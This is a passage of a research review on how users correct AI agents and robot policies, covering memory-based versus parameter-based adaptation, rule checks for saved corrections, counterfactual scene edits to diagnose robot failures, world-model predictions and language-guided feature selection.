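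Thirty people each completed 20 tasks. Computer science doctoral students wrote abstracts for research papers, and professionals with data analysis experience made charts. Ten people worked with an agent that saved what it learned as written notes, ten with an agent whose parameters were updated after each task, and ten, for comparison, with an agent that did not adapt.

The table shows the average percentage of rubric criteria that the agent met. The adapted agent's score is for its first attempt at each task, before the user gave any feedback on that task.

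| Task | Where corrections were kept | Original agent | Adapted agent | After the user's help | 30 further tasks, original → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Notes | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 → 93.5 |
| Charts | Notes | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 → 92.1 |
| Abstracts | Parameters | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 → 93.0 |
| Charts | Parameters | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 → 91.2 |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains of 4.5 to 20.9%, but the upper figure does not match the table, where the rise from 69.0 to 81.1 is a relative gain of 17.5%. A different group of only five people used each kind of agent, so the table is weak evidence about whether notes or parameters work better. Notes have the practical advantage that users can read and correct them.

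Wang and colleagues also tested how much the extra ways of giving feedback mattered. They used the data from the agent that did not adapt to create notes from either all the users' actions or their messages alone. Notes from messages alone raised the score for abstracts from 80.8 to 81.9 and for charts from 66.4 to 68.0, while notes from all the actions raised the scores to 84.9 and 75.6.

This comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of messages. The users had all the options available, and if limited to messages, they would presumably have typed some of the corrections they made by editing. Their edits also shaped the scoring rubrics, so notes made from earlier rubric edits could contain criteria that came up again. The comparison is still good evidence that an agent should learn from a user's edits as well as from messages. For example, a user can drag a chart label to a better place,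 a correction that would be tedious to describe.

Some corrections carried over better than others. In the abstracts, the agents picked up 70 to 74% of users' preferences about surface form and terminology, but only 42 to 43% of their preferences about framing the problem and fitting the text to its context. In the charts, they met 94% of the requirements about web-page conventions but only 40% of those about what to highlight.

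An agent can also save a correction and then fail to follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 29 checks based on one person's past corrections to coding agents, such as telling them to clean up temporary files. Across six models, agents with no record of the corrections complied with 31.6% of them. Mem0, a memory system that retrieves relevant corrections, raised compliance to 42.5%. Showing the agent all the corrections as written rules raised it to 55.0%. Compliance reached 70.1% when each rule also specified where it applied and how to check it, and a program applied those checks while the agent worked.

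TellOnce creates rules from the corrections users make in conversation. It decides whether a correction should outlast the current task, records its scope and exceptions, and writes a check if it can make a reliable one. If the agent's work fails a check, the system can block the action or ask the agent to revise. Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce on new tasks after a period of corrections from simulated users. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce broke at least one preference in 39.2% of its responses, compared with 81.5% with the best competing memory system. When the agent received TellOnce's rules only as plain text, the rate was 58.7%, so about half of the improvement came from recording the rules well and most of the rest from the checks. Task scores barely changed.

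When an agent saves notes between sessions, it also matters where the user makes a correction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that accept a claim from the user, save it and rely on it later. Correcting the saved notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two turns spent editing the notes reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. The improvement was modest, perhaps because about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes afterwards. A user who asks an agent to forget something can open the notes to check whether it is still there.

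Another option is to update the model's parameters during a conversation. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, Wei, Wang and colleagues treat the user's feedback as a reward and use it to adjust a small subset of the parameters. This could capture preferences that are hard to write down, but the user can't find a mistake in the parameters and delete it.

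### Choosing a correction

A correction can work only if it can convey the information the agent lacks, such as how far to move when the robot stops short of the mug, or which mug to fetch when it brings the wrong one.

| Correction | What it can express | What it can't supply | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | A different target or step, if the policy uses the words | A missing skill | One run, unless someone repeats it |
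| One-sentence push (Kwon and colleagues) | How far, which way and when to move | A different target or a plan | Later runs of the same task, until the setup changes |
| Intervention with a reason (Bahety and colleagues) | A spatial condition, such as keeping a mug upright | Force, weight or a missing skill | Later runs, including some in new scenes |
| Spoken command (Shi and colleagues) | Any command that the robot has learned to follow | Movements outside its training | Until the robot resumes its own commands, or longer after fine-tuning |
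| Edit to an agent's plan or output | Preferences that are hard to describe | Much of the judgement behind the edit | Later tasks, if the agent learns from edits |
| Saved rule with a check (Zhou and colleagues) | A clear requirement and where it applies | A reliable check for every preference | Later tasks, until the user changes it |

The owner should start with the easiest correction that gives the robot the information it lacks. If the robot chooses the wrong object, the owner can give a clearer instruction, provide a few pictures of the right object, or remove the wrong one. If it misjudges a distance in the same way each time, a one-sentence correction is enough. If the right movement depends on where things are, the owner also needs to explain the reason for the correction. If the robot can't perform the movement at all, or abandons a task after the first step, the owner will probably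 need to provide demonstrations.

How long a correction should last depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants an orange today should ask for an orange and save nothing, because a saved preference could lead the robot to bring an orange tomorrow when they want an apple. A rule about keeping full mugs upright is worth saving, as long as it doesn't stop the robot from emptying one into the sink.

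## Finding the feature that caused the failure

Before recording demonstrations, an owner needs to know what to show the robot. If the robot fails because the mug is glass, ten recordings with a ceramic mug in different parts of the kitchen won't help. People find it hard to work this out unaided. In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues gave five people a similar problem, and none did better than random guessing.

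The pilot used VIMA, a simulated tabletop where a robot arm picks up one object and puts it on another. Each person got five tasks and had to choose the concepts that mattered, without being given an explanation of the robot's behaviour.

Two of the five people listed too many concepts. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects matter, but these people added the colours because they weren't sure how colour would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", the goal's colour and shape both matter, but they chose only the colour. The goal they saw was a pan, and they didn't imagine a scene with another blue object, such as a bowl, in its place.

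The pilot collected only 25 answers, so it could easily have missed a modest ability in its participants. It also counted an answer as correct if it named the concepts relevant to the task, which is slightly different from identifying what made the robot fail. Someone may know that the pan's shape matters without knowing that the robot failed because the flower was purple.

### Searching for the smallest edit

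In Peng and colleagues' diagnosis phase, the user watches a rollout, says that it failed, and records one demonstration from the same starting scene. A program then edits the scene, runs the unchanged policy from the edited version, and compares the policy's actions with the user's. It tries many edits and keeps the smallest one that makes the actions match. The user can look at the resulting run, called the counterfactual demonstration, for comparison.

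The user's demonstration saves a lot of watching. Without it, a person would have to judge every edited run.

To edit a scene, the program needs a description of it in terms of concepts. Peng and colleagues write Φ for the function that turns an image into such a description, which has an entry for each concept j of each object i. An entry is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the current value. If the possible colours are red, green, blue and yellow, a green mug has the colour entry (0, 1, 0, 0), and a row containing only zeros means that the mug is absent. An edit Δφ changes some of the entries, a function f applies the edit, and Φ⁻¹ turns the new description back into an image. If s_0 is the starting scene in which the robot failed, the edited scene is

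s_cf = Φ⁻¹(f(Φ(s_0), Δφ), s_0).

The original image s_0 appears a second time because Φ⁻¹ needs it to fill in whatever the description leaves out, such as the grain of the table.

The search looks for the edit Δφ that minimises

Σ 1[Φ(s_0)_ij ≠ Φ(s_cf)_ij], summed over all objects i and concepts j,

subject to |a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε at every step t.

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two descriptions differ in concept j of object i and 0 if they agree, so the sum counts the edits. The policy's action at step t in the edited scene is a_t^cf, and the person's action at the same step is a_t^h. The vertical bars denote the distance between the two actions, which Peng and colleagues compute by adding the absolute differences between their components. Two actions match if this distance is below ε.

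Suppose the robot knocks over a blue glass mug next to a white magazine, and the owner demonstrates how to lift the mug. The table shows invented results for five starting scenes, with ε set to 2 cm. Each distance is the largest at any step of that run.

| Starting scene | Edits | Distance from the owner's action | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue glass mug, white magazine (the real scene) | 0 | 14.0 cm | No |
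| Magazine made red | 1 | 14.2 cm | No |
| Mug made white | 1 | 13.1 cm | No |
| Mug made ceramic | 1 | 1.4 cm | Yes |
| Mug made ceramic and white | 2 | 0.8 cm | Yes |

The search keeps the blue ceramic mug. A white ceramic mug gives a closer match, but changing the colour isn't needed to get below ε. The owner can now compare the real run, in which the robot knocks over a glass mug, with a simulated one in which it lifts a ceramic mug from the same spot.

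The same search can show that a robot has misread its goal. If the owner asks for an orange and the robot brings an apple, the program may find that removing the apple makes the policy's actions match the demonstration. That would suggest that the apple triggered the failure, as the old targets did in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

A matching edit shows that one change would have been enough to correct the run, but other changes might have worked too. If an orange is hard to see against a patterned cloth, either a plain cloth or a brighter orange could solve the problem, and each is one edit under the formula. Because the answer may not be unique, Peng and colleagues show the user both runs and the proposed concept and ask whether the inference was correct.

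The search can only find concepts on its list, and Peng and colleagues' list covers the presence, colour and shape of objects. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the changes that harmed performance most were a moved camera and a different starting pose for the arm. A search limited to objects would probably find nothing useful for either. Peng and colleagues allow for such cases by including some test tasks in which the goal has moved, no listed edit fits, and the right answer for the user is "none".

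An empty result is still hard to interpret, because the demonstration may have caused it. Suppose the owner lifts the mug by its handle, while the policy always grips the rim. Even with a ceramic mug, the policy's actions would differ from the owner's by more than ε, and the search would reject the correct explanation. The same problem could occur if the owner hesitates for half a second at the start, since the formula compares actions at identical time steps. Peng and colleagues mention alternative measures that compare whole runs, such as dynamic time warping, which can stretch parts of one recording to line it up with another.

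### What the search costs

Peng and colleagues search for the feature by trying every alternative value, each of which needs its own rollout. A VIMA task has up to four objects (the one to move, the goal and up to two distractors), with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. Each object can take 28 other shapes or 80 other colours, which makes 108 edits per object and up to 432 in all, not counting removals.

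If no single edit works, the program has to try pairs. There are 4,704 ways to change two shapes, 38,400 ways to change two colours and 35,840 ways to change one of each, for a total of 78,944. If a rollout took ten seconds, the single edits would take 72 minutes and the pairs just over nine days. Running many simulations at once would shorten this, but an owner testing in a real kitchen can't do that and is unlikely to have a mug in 81 colours.

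The researchers shortened the search by first checking whether an object's presence affects the robot's behaviour at all. If removing either distractor makes no difference, the program can ignore both, which leaves 216 single edits. Their search also used privileged information about the order in which to consider the objects. They acknowledge that this approach may not be practical and suggest learning from similar tasks which edits are likely to matter. They also suggest replacing the discrete list with continuous quantities, so that the program could improve an edit gradually instead of testing every possibility.

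Peng and colleagues define a policy as a function with one action for each state, so rerunning the same scene gives the same result. Newer policies such as π0.5 build their movements from random numbers and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If none of the 432 edits helped but the robot had a 5% chance of matching the demonstration on each attempt, the search would produce about 22 matches by luck. The program would therefore need to run every matching edit several more times before showing one to the user.

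### Whether people read the comparison correctly

The main user study had 20 participants, whom Peng and colleagues tested in person at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). About a quarter had a technical background and only 10% had worked with machine learning. They saw failures in three simulated environments:

- 2D Navigation, where an agent moves across a small picture to a coloured goal
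- Minigrid, where it picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes through to a goal
- VIMA, with its much longer list of shapes and colours

Participants first learned what the environments contained, which concepts could vary and what a counterfactual demonstration was. They then did 12 tasks, six of them in VIMA. In some tasks the researchers had changed an object's colour or shape, in others they had added a distractor, and in the rest they had changed something other than the concepts participants had been told could vary, such as the goal's location. Participants had to name the object and the concept responsible for the failure, or answer "none".

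People who saw the counterfactual demonstration were more accurate than people who saw only the failed run. The difference was significant in all three environments (p < 0.001 in each) and largest in VIMA, which had the most possible answers. Peng and colleagues report the accuracies themselves only in a chart.

The direction of this result is easy to believe, because a counterfactual demonstration differs from the failed run in one feature of the scene, and that feature is normally the answer. As with Das and colleagues' explanations, people receive a correct diagnosis, and the experiment tests whether they can use it. When the cause was unlisted, no valid counterfactual existed, so a participant who saw no counterfactual had a strong hint that the answer was "none".

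It is less clear how the researchers made the comparison. They call the study between-subject, meaning different people took part in each condition. But they also describe the same people answering from the failed run, then seeing the counterfactual and answering again. They report 240 responses, which doesn't settle the matter. That total is one answer from each of 20 people on 12 tasks, while two answers per task would make 480.

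If the same people did answer twice, part of the improvement could have come from seeing the failure a second time. The researchers could have measured that effect by showing some of them the failed run twice. Their chi-squared test also treats every answer as independent, although each person gave at least 12. The exact p-values are therefore unreliable, though a large enough difference would still be significant under a better analysis.

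The test conditions were also easier than those in a home. A program the researchers call an oracle supplied the demonstrations, so no counterfactual depended on a participant's clumsy or unusual movements. Participants knew from the start which concepts could vary, and the simulators could edit each one cleanly.

*A faster way to teach a robot*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, lists tests on real robots among the next steps and quotes Peng as saying that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". The study supports the narrower claim that people can recognise the relevant difference between two runs when a program has already found it. The pilot suggests that they have trouble imagining the alternatives themselves.

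Still, this kind of explanation works with any policy that a program can run in an edited scene, unlike the attention masks in the earlier study by Peng, Ho and colleagues.

### Earlier counterfactuals for game agents

Counterfactual explanations were already common for image classifiers, where they show the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play video games. For a given moment in a game, they picked an action the agent had not chosen and used a generative network to draw a similar screen on which the agent would have chosen it.

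In a user study, people without expertise in machine learning watched a replay of an agent playing Space Invaders, then saw ten pairs of screens, each with an extra image that highlighted what had changed. People also rated how realistic screens looked on a six-point scale. Real screens averaged 4.97, counterfactual screens 4.00, and screens from a version of the network with a part removed 1.93.

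A later paper on the same method, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), describes the realism test in more detail. Thirty people viewed ten screens of each kind in random order. The researchers had also tried an existing explanation method for comparison, but it either returned the original screen or covered it in random specks.

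An unrealistic edit to an image could mislead a diagnosis. Olson and colleagues point out that an agent's preferred action can change because an image looks obviously wrong, or because of differences too small for a person to see. If the policy behaves well after a program turns the glass mug into a ceramic one, the cause may be the material or a slightly sharper edge left by the editing. To check, a user can have the same program replace the glass mug with another glass mug. If the robot now succeeds, the material isn't the explanation.

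*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares its counterfactual screens with those from Olson and colleagues' method. It uses agents that were trained differently, including three that play a maze game with ghosts, and a normal and a flawed agent that play Space Invaders. Its user study used moments selected with HIGHLIGHTS-Div, a version of the HIGHLIGHTS tool for summarising an agent's behaviour. Comparing agents this way could help viewers notice what each one responds to, which is closer to finding a misread goal than to explaining one bad move.

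Each of these images explains a single choice. A robot that knocks over a mug may have gone wrong several steps before touching it, and changing one action might not have prevented the failure. Peng and colleagues let the policy continue from the edited scene to the end, so the user can see whether the whole attempt succeeds. This requires a way to predict what happens after each action, which the simulator provides in their experiments.

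### Edited photographs and predicted video

Without a simulator of a home, engineers can use recent image-editing models to change a photograph of it from a written description. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses these models to look for weaknesses in robot policies that rely on camera images. An engineer chooses changes the robot may encounter where it will work, such as an unfamiliar object in the scene. The method, Roboart, edits ordinary camera images to show each change, then uses anomaly detection to predict how much the policy's performance will drop.

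Roboart doesn't run the robot, so it avoids hundreds of rollouts. It starts from normal scenes and looks for what would make the policy fail, whereas an owner starts from a failure and wants to know what would make the policy succeed. It could still help the owner choose which concepts to try first, but it can't replace the search, because an image can be unusual in ways that don't affect the robot's movements.

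A program can use a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, to simulate how a run would continue. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo for this purpose in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Their system edits a real scene, for example by adding a new object or changing the background. It then generates video, from several camera angles, of what would happen as the policy acts. The team checked the system against more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

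Peng and colleagues' search needs little more than that, although they built it to evaluate policies, not to explain one owner's failed run. The two uses require different kinds of accuracy. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that success rates in predicted video don't always match real ones but help rank policies. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and a world model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real rates, so an engineer would pick the right policy. But an owner who wants to know whether the robot would have lifted a particular mug could easily get the wrong answer, because the model overestimates how often each policy succeeds.

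World models often wrongly predict success, which is the error that would do the most harm here. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful robot runs, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They carried out the altered movements to see which ones failed. Published world models often predicted success for the runs that had failed.

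The researchers' remedy, CureWM, trains a model further on the altered runs, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. The table compares CureWM with the same amount of further training on the standard data. The model in this comparison gives each run a value between 0 and 1. All the altered runs in the training set came from LIBERO's Goal suite.

| Suite | Failed runs with a value above 0.5 | Successful runs with a value of 0.5 or less | Success ranked above failure (50% = guessing) |
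|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 49.5% → 74.3% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 52.2% → 62.9% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 46.6% → 58.7% |
| Long | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 48.3% → 49.3% |

Before the repair, the model's values separated successful runs from failed ones no better than guessing. On the Long suite, the model gave almost every run a low value, so it rarely overrated a failure, but its values didn't distinguish failures from successes. CureWM didn't change that. In two tests with a cup and a real robot arm, a video model trained further on only successful runs produced images closer to success for 27 of 30 failed runs. Two models trained with CureWM did so for 10 and 12 of the 30.

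Xu and colleagues changed the robot's movements but not the scene, so they didn't test predictions for an edited mug. Their finding still matters for a search that only compares actions. Suppose the gripper closes beside the mug, but the world model shows the mug inside the gripper. The policy then receives images of a successful grasp and continues as though the robot were holding the mug. Its remaining actions could closely match the owner's demonstration, and the search would accept an edit that had corrected nothing.

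*StressDream* (2026) describes a possible safeguard: steering a video world model towards a failure described in words, while keeping the robot's actions the same. Ordinary predictions often miss failures that the steered model generates, and the method is meant to produce a failure only where one is plausible. A program could retest a promising edit by steering the model towards a dropped mug, and discard the edit if the drop looks likely.

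For some failures, a single edited photograph may be enough to find the cause. The policy's first action depends only on what it observes at the start, so a program can edit that image, run the policy once and compare the resulting action with the owner's first movement. In VIMA, this test is almost as informative as a full run because one action describes an entire pick-and-place movement. On an arm that moves in many small steps, the test might show that the robot starts towards the wrong object, but not that the mug will slip later.

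Once a program has proposed a cause, the owner can often test it with real objects. If the proposed cause is glass, the owner can put a ceramic mug of similar size in exactly the same place, run the robot several times, and then try the glass mug again. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on any model's predictions. An owner with no editing program can test a few guesses of their own the same way, starting with whatever is new in the scene.

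### Looking inside the policy

Researchers with access to a policy's internal workings can look for the cause of a failure without editing the scene. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MIND. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the policy's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

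These features are unlabeled, so the researchers interpret them by checking the robot's position, movement and surroundings when each one is active. They also raise or lower a feature and watch how the robot's actions change, which is better evidence that the feature influences them than correlation alone. MIND learns from successful and failed runs how the features change before a failure. These changes helped detect and explain failures in simulation and on a physical robot.

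Unlike the detector in *SAFE*, MIND uses the same features to raise an alarm and to explain it. But an owner can't learn from a feature linked to the gripper's height that the mug should have been ceramic. The model in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) has a similar limit, since it uses a video to label the error in the movement, such as a gripper that closed too weakly or too late. A manufacturer could use either kind of clue to shorten the list of edits. If the trouble begins as the gripper closes, the mug's material and shape are better candidates than the colour of the magazine.

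## Asking what should not matter and training on edited demonstrations

Suppose a robot failed to lift a glass mug, and the search has found that it would have lifted a ceramic one. In the feedback phase of their method, Peng and colleagues ask the owner whether the concept that differs between the failed run and the counterfactual demonstration, here the mug's material, should matter for the task. An owner who wants any mug will answer no, and one who considers the glass object a cup rather than a mug will answer yes.

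If the owner says the material is irrelevant, the program uses data augmentation to make copies of the owner's demonstration with other materials, then fine-tunes the policy on the original and the copies. If the owner says it is relevant, the program fine-tunes the policy only on the original. The process repeats if the robot still fails.

### How often people notice that a feature matters

Peng and colleagues asked the 20 people in their main user study this question. The researchers assigned the wishes themselves, so the same change could matter in one task and not in another. For example, the goal's colour matters for "go to the yellow goal" but not for "go to any goal". When the concept mattered, participants correctly rejected the proposed counterfactual 79% of the time.

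The study's design implies about 80 such answers, so 79% would be about 63 of them. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would run from about 69% to 86%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each person gave about four answers.

Participants' answers differed significantly between relevant and irrelevant concepts (p < 0.001), so they weren't all treating every concept the same way. But Peng and colleagues don't report how often people correctly accepted a concept as irrelevant. Someone who called every concept relevant would score 100% on the reported measure and never let the program edit anything.

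In the other 21% of cases, people failed to reject a change that should have affected the robot's behaviour. If the customer with the glass cup made this mistake, the robot would deliver the cup the way it delivers a mug. If an owner judges five features that matter, with an independent 21% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%.

A program could reduce this risk by asking again in a different way. For example, it could show a glass and a ceramic mug side by side and ask which the robot may bring. If the two answers were independent, both would be wrong only about 4% of the time. But someone who misunderstood the first question may well misunderstand the second.

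### From one demonstration to thousands

The program edits only what the robot sees and keeps the owner's actions. Let s_t^k be the image at step t with the irrelevant concept set to its kth value, and let a_t^h be the owner's action at that step. For continuous movements, a common form of behaviour cloning looks for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ ‖π_θ(s_t^k) − a_t^h‖², summed over all steps t and all values k.

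The target action a_t^h is the same for every k, so the policy can bring the sum to zero only by choosing the same action whatever the mug is made of.

The number of edited demonstrations grows quickly. The table shows how many a program could make from one recording in VIMA, the simulated tabletop with 81 colours and 29 shapes, if it used every combination.

| What the user calls irrelevant | Calculation | Demonstrations |
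|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Colour of the object to move | 81 | 81 |
| Colour and shape of that object | 81 × 29 | 2,349 |
| Colours of that object and the goal | 81 × 81 | 6,561 |
| Colours and shapes of both | 2,349 × 2,349 | 5,517,801 |

Changing one concept at a time would need far fewer demonstrations. For the colour and shape of one object, it would give 109 instead of 2,349, but the policy would see most new shapes in only one colour.

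These totals make the method appealing. In the article from MIT EECS, Peng says she wants "to demonstrate with just one mug", where a person might otherwise need thousands. But a program shouldn't edit everything. If it varied the colours and shapes of both objects, the policy would have to learn from a sample of 5.5 million combinations, most of which would vary things unrelated to the failure.

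All 2,349 demonstrations still contain the same movement. If the owner lifted the mug from the left side of the table, every copy shows a reach to the left. Editing the colour can teach the robot to ignore colour, but not to find a mug on the right. It may even strengthen a tendency to reach for a remembered position, which Zhang, Li and colleagues found to be common in the robot models they tested.

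Peng and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to expose this problem. In all three environments, the training goal was in a fixed place. The researchers moved objects only in the tasks whose cause of failure was not on the list of concepts, and they left those tasks out of the fine-tuning test.

### What the fine-tuning test measured

The test compared four ways of choosing which concept to edit:

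- at random, without asking anyone
- from the answers of people who had seen only the failed run
- from the answers of people who had also seen the counterfactual demonstration
- from perfect feedback, which always named the correct concept

The researchers tested each fine-tuned policy on 10 new tasks that matched the assigned wish and found that more accurate feedback led to better results. They report the success rates only in charts.

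The two conditions with people used their accuracy and not their individual answers. If participants had named the correct concept in, say, 80% of cases, the program edited the correct concept 80% of the time and chose at random otherwise. Call this accuracy q. If a random choice works about as well here as in the condition without feedback, the expected success rate is roughly

q × P_perfect + (1 − q) × P_random,

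where P_perfect and P_random are the success rates with perfect feedback and with random editing. Suppose these are 90% and 50%. People with an accuracy of 40% would then lead to a success rate of 66%, and people with an accuracy of 80% to one of 82%. (All of these figures are invented.)

The user study had already shown that people are more accurate when they see the counterfactual, so once editing the correct concept works better than random editing, the ranking of the two groups follows from the formula. The gap between perfect feedback and random editing is therefore the informative part of the test, because it measures how much it helps to know what to edit.

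One version of the paper's abstract states that the method reduces the number of demonstrations needed for fine-tuning, and the MIT EECS article repeats this, but the test did not measure such a saving. All four conditions start from a recorded demonstration and differ in how the program edits it. None of them has a person record five or ten more demonstrations instead. The test therefore supports better performance from the same recording, which makes a saving in human demonstrations plausible. In the proceedings version, Peng and colleagues claim better "sample efficiency of demonstrations", which fits this evidence more closely.

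The test also left out every task in which the changed concept was relevant, so it can't show how badly a policy performs after someone calls a relevant concept irrelevant. People made that mistake in 21% of cases.

### The cost of each mistake

If the owner wrongly calls a feature irrelevant, the program trains the robot to ignore something that matters. If the owner wrongly calls it relevant, the robot gets no edited copies, and the owner may have to record another demonstration, perhaps one for each new mug.

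Let p be the probability that the feature matters, C_ignore the cost of ignoring it if it does, and C_extra the cost of the extra work if it doesn't. Calling the feature irrelevant has the lower expected cost when

p × C_ignore < (1 − p) × C_extra,

which is the same as

p < C_extra / (C_extra + C_ignore).

If another demonstration takes 5 minutes and clearing up after a wrong delivery takes 45, the owner should call the feature irrelevant only if the chance that it matters is below 10%.

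One answer from a user may not reach that standard. In the study, the concept was relevant in about half of the tasks that raised the question. Even if participants had recognised every irrelevant concept, about 17% of their "irrelevant" answers would have been wrong (0.21 out of 1.21). At home, the proportion of wrong "irrelevant" answers depends on how often the features the program proposes matter. If only one in ten did, it could be as low as 2%.

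Calling a feature relevant when it isn't usually does little harm, but a policy that still responds to colour can learn a shortcut from it, as the policies in Xing and colleagues' experiments did with camera viewpoints. This mistake is easier to discover than the opposite one because the robot keeps failing in front of the owner. A robot that wrongly ignores the difference between a cup and a mug may work well until both are on the table.

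### New movements and partial preferences

A user who would accept any mug may say that its shape doesn't matter. The robot should then fetch a wide mug as readily as a narrow one, but it may have to grip the wide one differently. Pairing images of the wide mug with the movement recorded for the narrow one would train the robot to close its gripper in the wrong place.

The user's answer therefore settles only whether the robot should still do the task. Somebody also has to check whether the same movement would work. Much of this problem does not show up in VIMA, because its actions specify only where to pick up an object, where to put it and how to turn it. A robot with fingers also has to fit them around a handle or rim.

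In a simulator, a program can replay the movement on each edited object and keep only the successful runs, as Fei and colleagues did when they made training data for *LIBERO-Plus*. If the movement worked for 12 of the 29 shapes, the program would keep 12 × 81 = 972 of the 2,349 demonstrations, assuming colour doesn't affect the grip. The owner would have to demonstrate the other shapes or find another way to teach them.

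Edited images can't correct a sensor problem either, such as a depth camera that barely registers real glass.

With a single yes or no, the user also can't express a partial preference, such as accepting blue and green mugs but not red ones. The method could be extended to let the user tick the acceptable colours, with copies made only for those.

That wouldn't teach the robot to leave red mugs alone. After training on mugs in blue, green and perhaps a dozen other accepted colours, the policy might well treat a red one the same way, because nothing in its training shows what else to do. The owner would need at least one demonstration in which a red mug is on the table and the robot takes a different mug or none.

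### Letting a language model choose the features

Most people would agree that a mug's colour doesn't affect whether it can hold water, so owners shouldn't each have to tell a program this. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to identify what matters for a task. The method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), starts from a short description of the task, such as "something that can hold water", and prompts GPT-4 for a yes or no on whether each type of object and each colour fits. For this description, the relevant objects are pans, bowls and containers, and any colour will do.

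LGA doesn't make edited copies. It turns the camera image into a mask, with ones wherever there is a relevant object and zeros everywhere else, and trains the policy on that. The policy sees neither the instruction nor the objects that GPT-4 left out. If f(s, ℓ) is the mask for image s and instruction ℓ, training minimises the average of

‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

over the demonstrated actions a. A red bowl and a blue bowl in the same position give almost the same mask, so the policy has no way to learn a preference for one colour.

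The researchers tested LGA on 13 tasks in VIMA, training each policy on 10 to 50 demonstrations. At every number of demonstrations, LGA succeeded more often than both ordinary behaviour cloning and a stronger version that added noise to the recordings. This is more direct evidence than the 2023 study provides that fewer demonstrations are needed. But a program produced the demonstrations, which covered a range of suitable objects, so the test doesn't show how well one recording made in a kitchen would work.

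In a user study with 18 people, choosing the features by hand took significantly longer than correcting a list that GPT-4 had filled in (p < 0.001). The robot performed about as well with the corrected lists as with GPT-4's original ones, so a person's check added little on tasks like these, where common knowledge is enough. A check could add much more when the right answer depends on the owner, as it does with the glass cup.

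People also chose features much better here than in the 2023 pilot, where nobody beat random guessing, but the tasks were different. In the later study, people worked through an example and could see the full list of features in words and pictures. They also had to say what fitted a description, not judge how a policy would react to it. This suggests that a household robot should give its owner a list to correct instead of an empty box.

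Errors in the list are unequal in the same way. The language-guided abstraction (LGA) study notes that a policy fails if the mask leaves out something necessary, while including something unnecessary makes learning less efficient. Leaving something out is especially risky with a mask because the policy can't see the missing object. A more cautious version of LGA gives the policy the original image as well as the mask. Like the ordinary version, it handled new colours and added objects better than behaviour cloning did.

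LGA works only with features that a program can outline in an image and describe in words. The researchers say it may miss relative position, so it might not help with "the mug behind the kettle". In the VIMA tests, the simulator supplied perfect outlines and labels.

### Preferences that the user never mentioned

An instruction may leave out what the user cares about most. For example, "throw away the can" gives GPT-4 no indication that the objects on the floor matter. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for clues to what was left out in the demonstrations. Suppose the person walks straight over a shirt in one recording but goes round a drill in another. The instruction and the mask LGA produces are the same for both scenes, so something unstated must explain the different paths.

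The PLGA method compares pairs of demonstrations. When two movements differ by more than a set amount even though the masks match, PLGA describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks for possible preferences, with a probability for each. GPT-4 might suggest that the user avoids electronics, avoids hard objects or avoids clutter.

PLGA then decides whether to ask the user by calculating the entropy of these probabilities,

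H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

If three possible preferences have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.92 bits. This is below the researchers' threshold of 1.0, so the program would accept the most likely preference. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.57 bits, so the program would ask the user. Using natural logarithms would lead to the same decisions in this example. GPT-4 then uses the preference to make a new list of relevant features.

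This approach can handle some partial preferences. In one simulated task, the user wanted the robot to pick up a ripe tomato, so red and dark red were acceptable but green was not. A mask can leave out the green tomato so that the robot has nothing to reach for. Edited copies of a demonstration with a red tomato don't have that effect.

The evidence for PLGA is weaker than for LGA. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and behaviour cloning across nine simulated tasks, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. The researchers tested each policy on five scenes per task, so one extra success raised its success rate by 20 percentage points.

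A second experiment covered personal preferences, such as a favourite food, that GPT-4 couldn't be expected to guess. Twelve people stated their preferences in their own words and, for comparison, corrected lists of features. They found stating a preference significantly less effortful and less frustrating than correcting a list. Policies that used the stated preferences also did significantly better than LGA's, which used only the task description. The researchers scored success against the lists that the same people had corrected, so any mistakes in those lists affected the scores.

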